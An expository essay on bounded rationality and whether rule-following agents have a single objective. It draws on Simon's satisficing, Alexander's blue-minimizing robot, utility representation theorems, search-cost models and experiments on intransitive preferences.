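# Bounded rationality and heuristics: why agents that follow rules of thumb may have no single objective

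## What it means to have a single objective

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited time, information and computing power decide what to do. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, introduced the term in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the usual model in economics at the time as a person who knows every option, foresees the consequences of each, and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one. Simon wanted a theory that fit real organisms. These organisms, like many machines, rely largely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, which are decision procedures that ignore some of the information or stop before weighing every option.

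An agent that always picks the best option has an objective more or less by definition, since "best" implies some standard. Economists formalize that objective as a utility function, which assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For an agent that follows rules of thumb, it is much less clear whether such a function exists, or what it would mean for the agent to "have" one.

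### A robot that shoots at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay by Scott Alexander, describes a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot's entire program is a loop in which it rolls forward a fixed distance and sweeps its camera across the scene. If the blue component of the image passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue area, and rolls on.

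Anyone watching the robot would say that it destroys blue objects, and would start guessing why. It might be a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye, or the Department of Homeland Security might have built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. In either case, "blue-minimizer" seems a fair name for it.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram five metres in front of it. The robot shoots the hologram, to no effect, and does so again on every later visit. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world would shoot the projector. Next, someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this unless the person fitting the lens is wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots yellow things without trying to correct for the change.

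The robot would behave the same way even if it had a side module as clever as a human being, which could watch the robot's actions but not read its code. The module might decide that its mission is to eliminate blue, learn exactly how hologram projectors work, and be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow. The laser would still fire at whatever registers as blue, because the code that fires it takes no input from the module.

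Alexander thinks the first mistake was calling the robot a blue-minimiser. The Department of Homeland Security had the goal of fighting people in blue uniforms, but that goal was lost when programmers turned it into code. He calls the resulting robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He considers revising the goal to say that the robot minimises whatever its present visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms. He rejects this as overfitting, which in statistics means fitting a curve so closely to existing data that it fails to predict new data.

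That verdict is persuasive about what goes on inside the robot, but it does too little to settle whether any utility function could describe the robot's behaviour. Explaining why requires some technical background.

### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) treats an agent's preferences as answers to a questionnaire that asks, for every pair of options x and y, whether the agent prefers x, prefers y, or regards the two as equally desirable. The answers must meet two conditions. Completeness requires an answer to every question. Transitivity requires that if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z, and likewise when "is at least as good as" replaces "is preferred to". A set of answers that meets both conditions is called a preference relation, or ranking.

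Both conditions are more demanding than they seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three ways in which completeness can fail. An agent may have a full ranking that it has not yet discovered, in which case reflection would fill the gap in exactly one way. There may be several ways to fill the gap, with nothing yet to determine which the agent will settle on. Or the gap may be impossible to fill, as when somebody asked whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda finds no common scale for the two. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to which of these applies. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that people always do something, even if that is refusing to choose, so anyone who defines preference by choice can never find an incomplete preference.

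Violations of transitivity are common enough to show up in a questionnaire. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 questions online, covering every pair from a set of nine holiday packages that varied in city, hotel, food and price. Only 15% of the roughly 1,300 respondents gave answers with no violations, and the median respondent was inconsistent on six of the 84 possible groups of three packages. The questionnaire's designers describe it as long and exhausting, so the results show that violations are easy to produce but are weaker evidence of how often they occur in daily life. Many of the consistent respondents gave answers that fit a very simple rule, such as looking only at the price.

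If both conditions hold and there are finitely many options, a utility function exists. The proof constructs one by starting with the least preferred options and working up.

Any finite set of ranked options contains a worst one, or several tied for worst. This is trivial for one option, and it remains true as options are added one at a time. By completeness, each new option is either at least as good as the current worst or worse than it. If it is at least as good, the current worst is still a worst option. If it is worse, transitivity puts it below all the others too, and it becomes the new worst. We can therefore number the options by giving the worst ones 1, removing them, giving the worst of the rest 2, and continuing until none remain. One option then has a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it.

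The numbers show only the order in which the agent ranks the options. If an agent prefers a to b, is indifferent between b and c, and prefers both to d, the procedure yields 3, 2, 2 and 1, but 5, −1, −1 and −17 would represent the same preferences. Utility in this sense marks an option's place in the ranking. It does not measure pleasure or usefulness, and nobody is trying to accumulate it.

The restriction to finite sets matters because some complete and transitive rankings of infinite sets have no utility function that represents them. One example ranks all points in a square by their first coordinate, using the second only to break ties. For each value of the first coordinate, the utilities of the bottom and top points would mark the ends of an interval, and the intervals for different values could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction. But there are uncountably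 many intervals and only countably many fractions, so no such function exists. This problem does not arise for an agent choosing from a finite list of options.

### From rankings to behaviour

A questionnaire records attitudes, but someone observing a robot, an animal or a shopper mostly sees actions. The pattern behind those actions is called a policy, which fully specifies what an agent does in each situation. The blue-shooting program is a policy that maps camera images to movements of the wheels and the laser. In economics, the situations are usually menus, or sets of available options, and the policy is a choice function, which picks one option from every possible menu.

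A ranking produces a policy, which is to take the best option on the menu. Deriving a ranking from a policy is harder, because most choice functions don't come from any ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein note that with three options there are 24 possible choice functions, and only six of them fit a strict ranking, one for each way of ordering the options.

Those six are the ones that satisfy menu consistency, which means that removing an option the agent did not choose leaves its choice unchanged. A diner who picks soup from soup, salad and bread should still pick soup once the bread is gone. Choosing by a ranking has this property, since the best option in a large set is also the best in any smaller set that contains it. For finite sets, any agent whose choices are menu consistent is also choosing by a ranking. If the agent chooses from the full set, and each chosen option is removed before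 the next choice until none are left, the order of removal gives the ranking. This ranking fits every choice, because the highest-ranked option on any menu was chosen from a pool that still contained the whole menu, so by menu consistency the agent also chooses it from the menu alone.

Simple rules can fail this test. Suppose a voter orders the candidates from left to right and always picks the middle one. From candidates 1 to 5, the voter picks number 3. If 1 and 2 drop out, the voter picks number 4, even though 3 is still running. No single ranking of the candidates can produce both choices, because the first requires 3 to rank above 4 and the second requires the reverse. The voter follows a clear rule, but it depends on each candidate's position among those still running.

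Real people fail this test too, because their choices can depend on options they don't want. Osborne and Rubinstein offered about 1,300 people a choice between camera A, with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B, with a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels. 48% chose A and 52% chose B. They then added camera C, which was worse than B on both counts. Hardly anyone chose C, but B's share rose to 68% and A's fell to 30%.

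Such a switch can be sensible. In an example that the textbook takes from Luce and Raiffa (1957), a man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00, and orders the salmon. The waiter then says that there are also snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he takes the longer menu as a sign that the restaurant is good, and changes his order to steak. If "steak in a good restaurant" and "steak in a doubtful one" count as two options, a single ranking fits his behaviour again. Whether a ranking fits therefore depends on how the observer describes the options, and an observer who could describe them in any way could make any behaviour look like maximising.

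### Choices that involve risk

So far, the utility numbers don't measure how much more an agent likes one thing than another. This matters when outcomes are uncertain, because weighing a good chance of something decent against a small chance of something excellent requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for such comparisons to make sense. The conditions are three axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each.

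- Ordering. The agent's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which it is indifferent between Q and a lottery that gives P with probability p and R otherwise.
- Independence. If the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a gamble that gives P with probability p and R otherwise to a gamble that gives Q with probability p and the same R otherwise, for any p above zero.

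An agent that satisfies all three conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In symbols, V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger V.

Suppose Marianne likes bread best, then pineapple, then apples. The two ends of the utility scale are arbitrary, so let bread have utility 1 and an apple 0. By continuity, there is some lottery between bread and an apple that she likes exactly as much as a pineapple for certain. If that lottery gives a 60% chance of bread, a pineapple has utility 0.6. Now suppose she chooses between two other lotteries. The first gives bread or an apple with equal chances, for an expected utility of 0.5. The second gives a pineapple with probability 0.8 and an apple with probability 0.2, for an expected utility of 0.48, so she takes the first. If a pineapple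 had utility 0.8 instead, she would rank the three foods the same way, but she would take the second lottery because its expected utility would be 0.64.

The theorem leaves only the zero point and the unit of the scale free, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying Marianne's numbers by ten and adding five gives a scale that fits her choices equally well, but stretching only one part of the scale does not. The step from an apple up to a pineapple is one and a half times the step from a pineapple up to bread on every scale that fits her choices.

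Much of this depends on the independence axiom. Suppose Marianne prefers a guaranteed pineapple (utility 0.6) to an even chance of bread or an apple (expected utility 0.5). If a coin toss now decides whether she gets the option she chose or just an apple, the expected utilities fall to 0.3 and 0.25, and she still prefers the pineapple option. Many people violate this axiom in ways that some theorists find reasonable. Some also doubt the continuity axiom. It implies that someone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture, must accept some risk of the torture for a chance at the $100. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* leaves open whether refusing would be irrational.

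### Being described by a utility function and running on one

These theorems do not describe what happens inside the agent. Osborne and Rubinstein state explicitly that describing a person by a utility function does not imply that the person consults one. If Jill takes a banana over an apple, she does so because she prefers it. The banana's higher number records that preference and is not her reason for choosing it.

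Machines can be built either way, and the difference need not show in their behaviour. In a comment on Alexander's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines replacing the robot with one that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. The new robot predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn some other colour, and its utility function counts blue cells as bad. It compares the predicted results of its actions and picks the best, while the original robot checks a threshold. Dai stipulates that the two behave identically.

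Dai meant the example as a puzzle about machines that do have utility functions. It remains unclear what the second robot "actually wants" in the real world, because the world is not a grid of cells with colours built into them. A machine's utility function determines what it computes, but that alone doesn't tell us which real states of affairs the computation is about.

Economists find the same gap in people. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish behavioural preferences, the ranking that fits a person's choices, from mental preferences, the person's actual attitudes. They argue that if the person were a robot that took in menus and put out choices, the existence of a fitting ranking would have no mental meaning. It would mean only that the agent ends up with the same thing whether it chooses in one step or in several. They also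 describe a person whose rule of thumb happens to pick whatever makes that person least happy. The choices are consistent and a ranking fits them perfectly, but that ranking is the reverse of the person's actual preferences.

### Four claims to keep apart

"This agent has no single objective" can therefore mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Saying that an agent has no single objective can mean that it contains no representation of one. This is true of Alexander's robot but not of Dai's, and because the two behave identically, only inspecting their internals can show the difference. Even so, a ranking that places firing above rolling on when the image contains blue, and rolling on above firing when it doesn't, fits everything Alexander's robot does, including its shots at holograms and yellow targets. Alexander's complaint about overfitting is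 that such a ranking explains little.

A stronger claim is that no ranking fits the agent's choices. This would be true of the robot if it were programmed to fire at the middle one of the blue objects in its camera image. With five objects in view, it would shoot the third, but with the two on the left covered, it would shoot the fourth. Like the voter who picks the middle candidate, this robot violates menu consistency, so no ranking of targets can account for its shots. Even an agent that represents a definite objective can choose inconsistently, as a robot would if it had a utility function in memory but a faulty search procedure.

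An agent's behaviour may also fit different rankings in different contexts. The robot's shots fit a ranking that favours destroying blue objects when it has the ordinary lens, and one that favours destroying yellow objects when it has the inverting lens. Its behaviour is consistent within each setting and contradictory only when the two records are pooled. In Alexander's story, the robot consults the economist Robin Hanson, who proposes that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, who might agree to alternate days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality stresses that the Von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms constrain preferences at a single time, so a person who changes their mind between Monday and Friday about which of two things they prefer has not violated them.

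Last, the evidence may not show which ranking is the right one, even if there is a right one. Suppose the only record of the robot comes from places with ordinary blue objects, no holograms and no trick lenses. Every shot fits both the aim of destroying blue things and the aim of firing at whatever registers as blue. If all the blue things were uniforms, the shots also fit the aim of killing terrorists. Rubinstein and Salant give a human example. An employer takes candidate A's file over candidate B's, and an observer concludes that the employer thinks A is the better candidate, when in fact the employer always takes the file on top of the pile. Reversing the pile would expose that rule, much as the hologram room helps with the robot. But even the hologram room leaves some doubt, because actions depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A robot that wanted to destroy blue objects and mistook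 the hologram for a solid object would fire at it too.

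## Satisficing: choosing what is good enough

An employer who always takes the file on top of the pile has no standard for candidates. A more sensible employer might read the files in order and hire the first candidate who seems good enough. Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets some threshold of acceptability. Psychologists call this threshold an aspiration level.

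### Simon's model of 1955

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people carry out the calculations in the economists' model when a choice has any real complexity. He proposed several simplifications that seemed closer to what people do.

The most basic simplification is to let payoffs take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. One could object that $25,000 is plainly better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon's main reply is that the seller rarely has both offers at the same time. Offers tend to arrive one by one, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

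Simon also dropped the requirement that all payoffs fit on one scale. Somebody comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige may have no common unit for them. In the model, this person sets a separate threshold for each, and a job is satisfactory if it meets all of them, that is, if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i, where Vᵢ is the job's payoff on criterion i and kᵢ is the threshold. This rule separates acceptable jobs from unacceptable ones, but it does not determine which of two acceptable jobs is better, or whether falling short on salary is worse than falling short on climate.

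A fixed threshold could be so high that no option passes, or so low that almost every option does. Simon therefore let the threshold, or aspiration level, rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also widen its search, and the more persistent it is, the more it will do this instead of lowering its aspiration level. An agent that examines options one at a time stops at the first satisfactory one.

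### An organism looking for food

In a 1956 sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon applied these ideas to an organism that lives on a mostly bare surface with a few scattered heaps of food. It can see only a short way, move only so fast, and store only so much energy. It wanders until it sees food, goes there and eats.

Whether this is good enough depends on the environment. Suppose that d paths lead on from every point, the organism sees v moves ahead, and a fraction p of all points have food. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view. If the organism's stores last for H moves, it must see food within H − v moves to reach it in time. The chance that it starves before its next meal is (1 − p) raised to the power (H − v) × dᵛ. With ten paths at each point, sight of three moves, stores for 100 moves and food at one point in 10,000, that chance is about 1 in 16,000.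 With sight of only two moves, it is 38%. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer implementation, likewise shows that vision and fairly direct movement matter when resources are rare.

The organism may also need water, or anything else it can run out of. Simon concluded that it does not need the utility function an economist might expect, which would set how much food is worth giving up for how much water. If its stores are large enough and the environment is rich enough, it can survive with a separate store for each need and a simple rule of priority, such as seeking whatever is closest to running out.

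That is a good argument that an agent can balance several needs without representing a single objective. It doesn't rule out a ranking that fits the organism's choices. An observer could still say that the organism prefers eating when its food store is lower and drinking when its water store is lower, much as a ranking could fit everything Alexander's robot did.

### Goals that the agent never combines

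The German economist Reinhard Selten worked out in more detail how an agent might pursue several goals without measuring them on a common scale. The theory dates from a 1962 paper with Heinz Sauermann, and *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) describes it as a general model of non-optimising behaviour. The agent has a scale of possible aspiration levels for each goal, and at any time it aims for one level on each scale. It doesn't know in advance which combinations of levels are feasible, but it can find out whether a particular one is. An urgency order determines which goal it tries to improve first.

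Suppose a firm cares about profit and market share, each measured in levels from 1 upwards. The two levels can add up to at most 4, and profit is the more urgent goal. If the firm starts by aiming for level 1 on both, it raises its profit target to 2 and then to 3. It can't go further on either goal, so it stops at profit 3 and share 1. If it starts by aiming for profit 1 and share 2, it raises its profit target once and stops at profit 2 and share 2.

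The firm's goals, urgency order and opportunities are the same in both cases, and only its starting point differs. It would stay at whichever result it reached first, but this does not show that it is indifferent between the two, because its procedure never compares them.

### Rational results and rational procedures

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes substantive rationality from procedural rationality, which an agent that satisfices can still have. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. If the goal is to find the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements, the substantively rational answer depends only on that goal, the prices and the contents of the foods. Procedural rationality concerns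 the method for finding that answer, including how much calculation it takes.

Satisficing and optimising differ when the best answer exists but cannot be found in practice. Simon's main example is chess, which has clear rules and a clear goal and is far simpler than most of life. In the 1955 paper he estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ different sequences. By looking for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, he reduced this to fewer than 100 in the two positions he tried. Later studies found that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, adjust what they hope to get from a position, and stop when a move seems good enough. Simon notes that chess books mostly teach procedures of this kind.

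Computers were still weak chess players in 1976. They now beat every human, but they also stop searching at some point and estimate how good the positions they have reached are.

The chess argument shows that a rational agent may have to use rules of thumb. It gives no reason to think that such an agent lacks a single objective, since the chess player's single objective is to win. With unlimited computing power, the player could find the best move. A job-seeker with the same power still couldn't identify the best job without deciding how much salary a pleasant climate is worth.

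### The same flats in a different order

Suppose someone is looking for a flat and will take the first one that scores at least 6. Three flats are available, with scores of 6, 9 and 7. The flat-hunter takes the 6 if they view the flats in that order, and the 7 if they view them in reverse. The choice depends on the viewing order even though the same flats are available, and neither order leads to the 9.

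A ranking can still fit a satisficer's choices, as Rubinstein and Salant (2006) show in *A model of choice from lists*. They treat the options as a list and assume that a satisficer who finds nothing satisfactory takes the last one. The ranking then has two tiers, with all satisfactory options tied at the top and all unsatisfactory ones tied at the bottom. Ties in the top tier go to the first option on the list, and ties in the bottom tier go to the last. More generally, a ranking with this kind of tie-breaking exists exactly when deleting an unchosen option from the list never changes the choice.

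The ranking fits what the flat-hunter does but poorly describes what they want. It treats the 6, the 7 and the 9 as equally good, but the flat-hunter would presumably take the 9 if they could see all three at once.

The result also depends on the threshold staying fixed. Suppose it starts at 8 and falls by one after each rejection. The flat-hunter sees flats that score 5, 7 and 9, in that order, so they reject the 5, lower the threshold to 7 and take the 7. If the 5 goes off the market before the search begins, they see the 7 while the threshold is still 8, reject it and take the 9. Removing a flat they didn't want has changed their choice between the other two. No ranking of the flats fits this behaviour, even with a rule for breaking ties. Simon's adjustable aspiration level can therefore produce a much more serious inconsistency than a fixed one.

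Order matters in practice too. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981, which found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time and a flight on the first screen almost 92% of the time. These figures alone don't prove that the agents were satisficing, since the first flight may often have been the best.

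Salant explains order effects in terms of memory. He models the chooser as a simple machine that reads through a list and whose only memory is its current internal state. Satisficing needs one state, "still looking". Maximising over n possible options needs n − 1 states, because the machine has to keep track of the best option so far, unless that is the best of all n, in which case it can stop. Salant proves that any rule that needs fewer states than maximising must depend on the order of the list.

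Order can also affect which options people examine. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal, with seven recommended papers, numbered arbitrarily, and time to read only three. Of these students, 79% chose to read paper 1, but only 14% chose paper 5. An editor who reads three papers this way could pick the best of those three and still miss the best of the seven.

This makes satisficing hard to detect from final choices. Dean (2017) explains in the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* that a satisficer who always views the options in the same order will make choices that also fit ordinary maximising. If the order varies and nobody records it, satisficing is compatible with any choices, because every option might have been good enough and the person might have seen the chosen one first.

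### Is this just maximising with search costs?

In *The Economics of Information* (1961), the economist George Stigler treated shopping around for a low price as an economic decision. A buyer should keep asking for quotes until the expected saving from another one no longer covers the cost of getting it. One could therefore object to Simon that a satisficer is simply a maximiser who takes the time and effort of searching into account.

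Dean's slides derive the threshold that such a maximiser would use. Suppose that looking at another option lowers the searcher's utility by k, the best option so far has utility s, and f is the probability density of the utility of an option not yet seen. The searcher can go back to earlier options, so a new one helps only if its utility exceeds s. The expected gain from looking is therefore the integral of (u − s)f(u) over u above s. This gain shrinks as s rises, and the optimal threshold is the value of s at which it equals k.

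Suppose the flat-hunter knows that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the best flat so far scores s. A new flat beats it with probability (10 − s)/10, and when it does, it is better by (10 − s)/2 on average, so the expected gain from another viewing is (10 − s)²/20. If the flat-hunter would give up 0.8 points of flat quality to avoid a viewing, another viewing is worthwhile only while s is below 6. If they would give up only 0.2 points, the threshold rises to 8.

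The same threshold applies however many flats are left. With one left, the flat-hunter should view it if the best score so far is below 6. With two left and a best score below 6, at least one more viewing is worth making. If the best score is above 6, they would stop after the next viewing whatever they found, and that viewing isn't worth making on its own. The argument extends to three flats, four and so on.

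So the person who took the 6 in one order and the 7 in the other may have had a single objective, to maximize the expected score minus the cost of viewings. Order-dependent choices alone don't refute the objection.

### An experiment with sums

The optimal-search model, however, predicts that the threshold falls when options take more effort to examine and doesn't depend on how many options there are. Testing this requires observing how people search as well as what they choose.

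*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) reports an experiment in which New York University students chose among dollar amounts written as sums, such as "four plus eight minus four". The screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven operations. In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices and missed the best option 38% of the time. The failure rate was 7% with 10 short sums and 65% with 40 long ones.

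In the main version, 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked within two minutes. The computer paid them according to what they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. This gave them a reason to keep the best option they had found selected at all times, so the record of their selections showed how their search progressed.

In a one-by-one search, people mostly switch from worse options to better ones. The records of 68 of the 76 students fitted this pattern clearly better than random switching would. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these 68 students stopped searching.

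| Options on screen | Threshold, short sums | Threshold, long sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A rule of stopping above these values and continuing below them matched 78% to 90% of the students' decisions, depending on the condition, compared with 50% for random stopping. A fixed time limit for each search fitted badly, because students who found a good option early tended to stop early. Caplin and colleagues also considered whether students had looked at every option but miscalculated. With forty long sums, a model based on this explanation predicted a failure rate of 44%, but the actual rate was 81%.

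The evidence that the students used thresholds is therefore strong, but the optimal-search model only partly predicted where those thresholds would be. They fell when the sums were longer, as predicted, but rose with the number of options, which should have had no effect. In the main version, they should also have fallen during each round, because further search became less likely to affect the payment as the round went on, but the researchers found no evidence of this. They suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking around in a large selection helps people learn what is available. The students didn't need to learn this in the laboratory, because the instructions included a graph of the distribution of values.

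The estimates assume the same threshold for everyone in a given condition, and some students fitted it poorly. People may also mix the two approaches. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. They found that people were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, but that their rule for when to stop looking combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

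### What an agent must know to set its threshold

Simon anticipated the objection. An appendix to his 1955 paper works out the best acceptance price for someone selling a house. Each day, this price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and continuing optimally. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. They can expect $15,000 on the third day, so on the second day they should refuse anything lower. The second day's offer has a 50% chance of being above $15,000, and if it is, it will average $17,500. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $16,250, and should refuse anything lower on the first day.

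Once the seller has a threshold, they only have to compare it with the latest offer. To set it optimally, they need what Simon calls "virtually complete information" about the probability of offers on all the later days that matter. A seller without that information can start with a high price, watch the offers that come in, and adjust the price until an offer is acceptable. Simon thought this was the kind of rational adjustment people can actually make.

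If searching is costly, the agent must also know the cost in the same units as the payoff. Simon grants that an agent that knew both would have an optimal amount of searching to do, but his central claim is that organisms generally don't know the costs and have no set of weights for combining several payoffs. In 1976 he conceded that satisficing can be formally described as optimising with a cost of computation, but maintained that the practical problem is still to find a workable procedure for making reasonable choices. Calculating the best threshold also takes effort, and an agent that tried to optimise that effort would face a further calculation. Later work on resource rationality, which studies the best use of limited computation, addresses this problem.

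The objection is strongest when the payoff has a single scale and the agent knows roughly what the remaining options are like and can compare the cost of search with the benefit. An experienced buyer of a standard product may be in this position. They don't have to calculate the integral, because a threshold learned by trial and error could end up close to the optimal one. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the experiment with sums shows that observing people stop at a threshold isn't enough to answer it.

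The objection is much weaker for Simon's job-seeker or Selten's firm. The formula for the optimal threshold requires a utility for each option, which they lack. Adding search costs doesn't provide one. In Selten's theory, the resources used in making a decision can be another goal, with its own aspiration level and no rate for trading it off against the other goals.

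## Choosing attribute by attribute, and preferences that run in a circle

Someone who cannot say how much salary a pleasant climate is worth can still choose between two jobs. They can take the better-paid one if the difference in pay is large, and the one with the better climate if the difference is small. They don't need to put pay and climate on a common scale or give each job an overall score. But even if they apply this rule perfectly, it can lead to choices that don't fit any ranking of jobs.

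### How a sensible rule produces a cycle

This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, compares the "lexicographic" part to alphabetising words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The "semiorder" part adds a threshold, so a small difference on the leading attribute counts as no difference.

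The psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are not perfectly reliable. When two candidates' scores differ only slightly, the employer therefore ignores the difference and chooses the more experienced one. Suppose the threshold for a small difference is ε and there are three applicants.

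| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

The difference in intelligence between x and y is ε, which does not exceed the threshold, so the employer decides on experience and picks x. The difference between y and z is also ε, so the employer again decides on experience and picks y. The difference between x and z is 2ε, which exceeds the threshold, so the employer decides on intelligence and picks z.

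A ranking would have to put x above y, y above z, and z above x, which is impossible. The employer twice overlooks a small loss of intelligence, but the two losses together are too big to overlook. The rule covers only pairs, so the employer needs some other way to choose among all three. Whichever applicant they pick, there is one of the other two whose withdrawal would make the employer switch, which violates menu consistency.

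Whether a cycle appears depends on how the threshold compares with the gaps between the options. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* considers someone who compares five gambles, A to E, by their worst outcomes first. A threshold of $4 or less gives the ranking A, B, C, D, E, and a threshold above $16 gives the reverse. Only thresholds in between produce a cycle, so an experimenter who spaces the options badly could miss a person who uses this rule.

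### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky tested whether he could reliably produce cycles in real choices. He used five gambles, each of which paid a fixed amount if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
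| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw the payoff as a number but the chance only as the size of the black sector, so small differences in payoff were easier to judge than small differences in chance. Tversky expected some students to choose by payoff when two gambles were neighbours on the list, and by chance or expected value when they were far apart.

He began with 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who mostly preferred the higher payoff in neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

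People who face the same choice 20 times often don't choose the same way every time, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. The matching version of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time.

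Six of the eight students violated this condition, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. Student 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

Student 4 described choosing by payoff when the difference between the gambles was small, and by probability when it was big. Tversky found that this described the student's actual choices well. When asked whether choosing this way could lead to intransitive preferences, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

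Tversky had picked students who already showed signs of the pattern, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment about people in general. He said that he was not trying to establish whether human preferences are usually transitive. The preselection matters less for judging whether a particular student has a cycle, because the main experiment tested each student on new choices. The pattern also depended on the spacing between the gambles. Of 36 other students who took the preliminary test with three sets of gambles, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, but only 6 did when the differences in chance were larger, and 8 when the differences in payoff were smaller.

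A second experiment gave similar results with imaginary college applicants, described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again preselected the participants, taking 15 of 36, and set the differences between applicants to suit each person's apparent threshold. About 31% of the groups of three applicants showed a cycle, compared with about 20% expected if weak stochastic transitivity held. None of the participants had noticed any cycles. When shown the results, one participant supposed they had made a mistake, but called the rule a reasonable way to choose after hearing it explained.

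### The adviser who picks the nearest place

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice of two places for each of their meetings. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni centre over the business library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time that pair is offered.

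She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to A and ranks the places A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches next to B and ranks them B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches next to C and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in voting in 1785. Three voters with these rankings produce a majority for A over B, B over C, and C over A, although each voter is consistent.

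The adviser's choices follow a mixture model, in which each choice comes from one of several consistent rankings, drawn at random. Such a model can produce a majority cycle, but not every pattern of choices. Suppose another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If these choices come from a mixture, her ranking puts B above A 10% of the time and C above B 10% of the time. At least 80% of the time, then, it puts A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. If she chooses A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain her choices.

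In general, a mixture of strict rankings must satisfy the triangle inequality, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1. Jim's adviser just satisfies it, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The other adviser violates it, with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. When someone must pick one option from each pair and there are at most five options, a mixture of strict rankings can explain their choices if and only if every group of three options satisfies the inequality.

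### One ranking with noise, or several rankings

Weak stochastic transitivity suits a different explanation of why choices vary, which is called a random utility model here. In this model, a person has one set of scores for the options, and random noise sometimes makes them choose the lower-scoring one. If the noise is equally likely to favour either option, the person chooses the higher-scoring option at least half the time. The majority choices then follow the scores and cannot form a cycle.

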